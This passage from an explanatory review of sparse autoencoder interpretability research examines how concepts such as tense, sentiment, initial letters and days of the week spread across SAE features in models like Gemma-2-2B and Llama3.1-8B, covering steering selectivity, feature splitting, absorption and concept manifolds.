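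The high D scores call for some caution, because the simulations with linear mixtures showed that D can rise just because a code has many more latents than factors. But the raw activations also far outnumber the four concepts and scored lower, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Some of the spread across features also comes from the constraints on their values. A feature can't be negative and is usually zero, so a natural way to encode tense is to use one feature for the past and another for the present. Similarly, a natural way to encode four domains is to use four features. Such a code is perfectly modular but not compact.

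The paper further concludes from the high informativeness and explicitness scores that the SAEs recover the concepts up to a linear transformation. The theorem behind this conclusion requires as many latents as factors, so it does not cover a code with far more features than concepts. The scores do show that a linear rule can predict the concepts from the features.

### How many features one concept needs

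The researchers then tested whether a single feature is enough to predict a concept. They limited a linear probe to the k features with the largest weights in a logistic regression, and measured the correlation between the probe's output and the true label. If one feature were enough, increasing k would not raise the correlation. For most of the SAEs, the correlation levelled off only at about ten features. For the ReLU SAEs, it was still rising between 10 and 50.

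Features can be modular and still be poor indicators of a concept. Suppose half of all sentences are in the past tense, and ten features each respond to a different tenth of those sentences. All ten are perfectly modular, but each misses nine tenths of the past-tense sentences.

| Features the probe may use | Correlation with past tense |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.00 |

Unlike completeness, this test can distinguish exact copies of a feature from features that carry different information. Ten exact copies of a past-tense feature would lower completeness as much as the ten separate features, but the probe would need only one of the copies. The results therefore suggest that the features of a concept carry partly different information, although averaging several noisy copies could also improve the correlation.

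Linear probes trained on the raw activations with the concept labels did much better than the best single SAE feature, except when the two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in training. A supervised probe is therefore the better choice for someone who already knows which concept to look for.

### Separate features without separate control

If a feature follows only sentiment, one might expect that changing it would change only sentiment. To test this, the researchers took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "positive" or "science", and set it to five times its highest value in training. They then ran the rest of the model and used probes on the last layer to measure the effect on every concept value.

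Selectivity is a feature's effect on its intended value divided by the sum of its effects on the values of the other three concepts. Independence is the effect of a concept value's own feature on that value divided by the sum of the effects that the other concepts' features have on it. The table gives the averages.

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
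|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Every average is below 1, so the side effects together were typically larger than the intended effect. The ratios are low partly because each feature has seven to nine unintended targets. A feature that moved every target equally would have a selectivity of about one eighth. At a selectivity of 0.25, the typical side effect is about half the size of the intended effect, and at 0.84 it is about 15%. Some features did much better than average, reaching a selectivity as high as 1.29.

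Steering one feature pushed the intended concept in the right direction, but it also moved other concepts. Because D was high and C was low, the researchers had predicted that steering one feature might be too weak to change its own concept but would leave the others alone. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output, instead of their correlation with the input, made the effects of steering larger but slightly less selective.

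Interactions between features do not explain the side effects. When the researchers steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Additive effects can still overlap. Suppose one feature raises "science" by 2 and "positive" by 1, and another raises "positive" by 2 and "science" by 1. Steering both raises each concept by 3, but each feature still affects both concepts.

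A feature can be modular without giving selective control, because modularity restricts what determines the feature's value but not what later layers do with it. The steering itself may also cause some of the side effects, because it sets one feature far above its normal range and leaves the concept's other features unchanged, a combination the model would not normally produce. The selectivity scores cover only this steering strength.

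A feature's effect can also depend on the surrounding text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*) removed single features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the model's next-token scores changed. They studied features that help to change a city's country without changing attributes such as its language. Among features with enough data, very few changed the scores in a single consistent direction: 5 of 7,715 in a ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in a Top-K SAE and 6 of 1,750 in a third design. Between 14% and 36% had effects confined to a few directions. These counts depend on the chosen thresholds, but the effect of a feature with a clear meaning can evidently vary with context.

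### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features in a larger SAE replace a broad feature in a small one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that represent whole texts as vectors. The table shows the features for words that begin with "a". Each entry is the share of examples with a given prefix that activated the feature.

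| SAE size | Feature | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | a | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | a | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 | ab | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 | ap | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 | as | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

Feature splitting reduces compactness. In the smaller SAE, one feature activates on nearly all the words that begin with "a", while the larger SAE needs four features to cover them. Splitting mostly preserves explicitness, because a linear rule can add up the four features. It also preserves modularity if the evaluator treats the whole prefix as one factor, since each feature still depends only on the prefix.

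In feature absorption, a general feature fails to respond in special cases that a narrower feature covers. The "a" feature in the larger SAE shows this, so the two phenomena overlap. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives another example from an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B. The SAE's feature for words starting with "s" missed 682 such tokens, and a feature for the fragment "st" covered 306 of them.

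Absorption reduces compactness in the same way, and it also reduces modularity if the evaluator lists the second letter as a separate factor. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of all words start with "s" and, independently, half have "t" as their second letter.

| Feature is active for | Bits about the first letter | Bits about the second letter |
|---|---|---|
| every word starting with "s" | 1 | 0 |
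| "s", but not "st" | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| "st" | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The last two features get 0 on all three modularity scores, although their sum recovers the first letter exactly. If the evaluator lists only the first letter, the second column disappears and both features count as perfectly modular. The same is true of split features. Absorption is more likely to mislead someone who reads the features, because the label "starts with s" doesn't show that the feature misses "stone".

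The cause is probably the pressure for sparsity. Encoding "stone" with both a general "s" feature and a narrow "st" feature takes two active features, but one combined feature could replace both. Zhang and colleagues found that as SAEs allowed more active features, the probability that the general feature accompanied the narrow one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99. In the densest SAEs, though, features became broad enough to respond to several concepts, so relaxing sparsity too far reduces modularity.

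### Features that respond to several concepts

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. In a ReLU SAE, a flat boundary separates the inputs that activate a feature from those that don't. So a single feature can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary can separate all the concept's examples from all other inputs.

Requiring several features to be active at once can isolate more concepts than a single feature can. This works when no outside example lies in or right up against the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all its examples. In one experiment, a cluster of points was surrounded by other clusters. The best single feature identified it with an F1 score of 0.405, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Requiring seven features together raised the score to 0.887.

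If each cluster counts as a separate concept, features like these aren't modular. Together, they can still make the surrounded cluster explicit, because a linear rule can count how many of the seven are active. Such combinations aren't always necessary. Across 15 categories of photographs and restaurant or shop reviews, the best ReLU score came from several features for 13 categories, but the best overall score came from a single Top-K feature for 12.

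A feature that seems to mix concepts may also follow a single concept missing from the evaluator's list. Zhang and colleagues discuss a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars, which might detect a shape they share. In Gemma-2-2B, they found a close match between a feature and a given first letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to follow something like "b near the start". A low modularity score therefore doesn't show whether the feature mixes concepts or the list is incomplete.

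### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts have values that form a cycle, such as the days of the week, or a continuous range, such as temperatures. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the activations for such concepts in the language model Llama3.1-8B lie along smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. One is capture, in which a small fixed group of features is active for every value, and their strengths give the position on the manifold. Another is shattering, in which each feature responds to a different region. Between the two is dilution, in which many features overlap and no small group covers the whole manifold.

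The table compares ideal versions of capture and shattering for the seven days. It assumes that the SAE has 10,000 features and that every feature involved is equally important. The days can be split into two groups in 63 ways, such as weekdays against weekends, and a linear rule can be tested on each split.

| Code | Features used | Modular? | Completeness | Splits a linear rule can make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
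| Capture, as a point on a circle | 2 | yes | 0.92 | 21 of 63 |
| Shattering, one feature per day | 7 | yes | 0.79 | 63 of 63 |

Shattering the circle of weekdays into one feature per day makes the code less compact but more explicit. None of the three criteria measures whether neighbouring days have similar codes. Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Friday on the circle, but after shattering, every pair of days is equally far apart. The decoder's directions can still preserve the circle, so the reconstruction may be accurate even though no single feature shows the shape.

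Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Capture worked best when about four features were active at a time, and got worse with fewer or more. They then tried five SAE designs on Llama3.1-8B and found mostly dilution, where rebuilding a manifold took many more features than it has dimensions. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some features that tracked the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that tracked the decade.

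This geometry may explain part of the trouble with steering. Raising one feature can push the activations off the manifold, whereas Bhalla and colleagues got smooth changes in the output by moving the activations from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday. The explanation is less convincing for the tense and voice features in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, because a concept with only two values does not form a curve.

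They also tried to recover the groups automatically by finding features that tend to activate together or exclude one another. The method found known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. A compactness score could then treat each group as one unit. But Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery unreliable, because some features respond to several concepts and make the groups less distinct.

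### A failure of the method or a faithful picture?

A concept may be spread across several features because SAEs break it up, even though the model represents it more simply. Peng and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. As their SAEs grew, the feature for words beginning with "a" first got worse and then recovered at the largest sizes. This decline disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones, which suggests that overly strict sparsity caused the splitting. About 70% of the feature directions in their SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, so most features did not simply break into smaller pieces.

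The linear probes in *From Isolation to Entanglement* support the same conclusion. For each concept value, a probe found one direction in the raw activations that identified it almost perfectly and was no better than chance at identifying unrelated concepts. So a suitable direction existed, but the SAEs did not represent it as a single feature. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a probe can add up several separate signals. For example, the direction for positive sentiment might combine signals for "brilliant", "remarkable" and similar words, which the model could represent separately.

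Alternatively, the concept itself may have several dimensions. No single latent can represent a cycle continuously, so a faithful code for the days of the week needs at least two latents. The features for years also seem to divide sensibly into decade and last digit, and an evaluator who listed those as two factors would find the code more compact.

Completeness doesn't distinguish between these readings, because it penalises both necessary and unnecessary spread. A better test compares the number of features a concept needs with the number of dimensions it occupies in the raw activations. By that test, the manifolds in Llama3.1-8B support both readings, because some of the spread is necessary but the SAEs use many more features than the shapes require.
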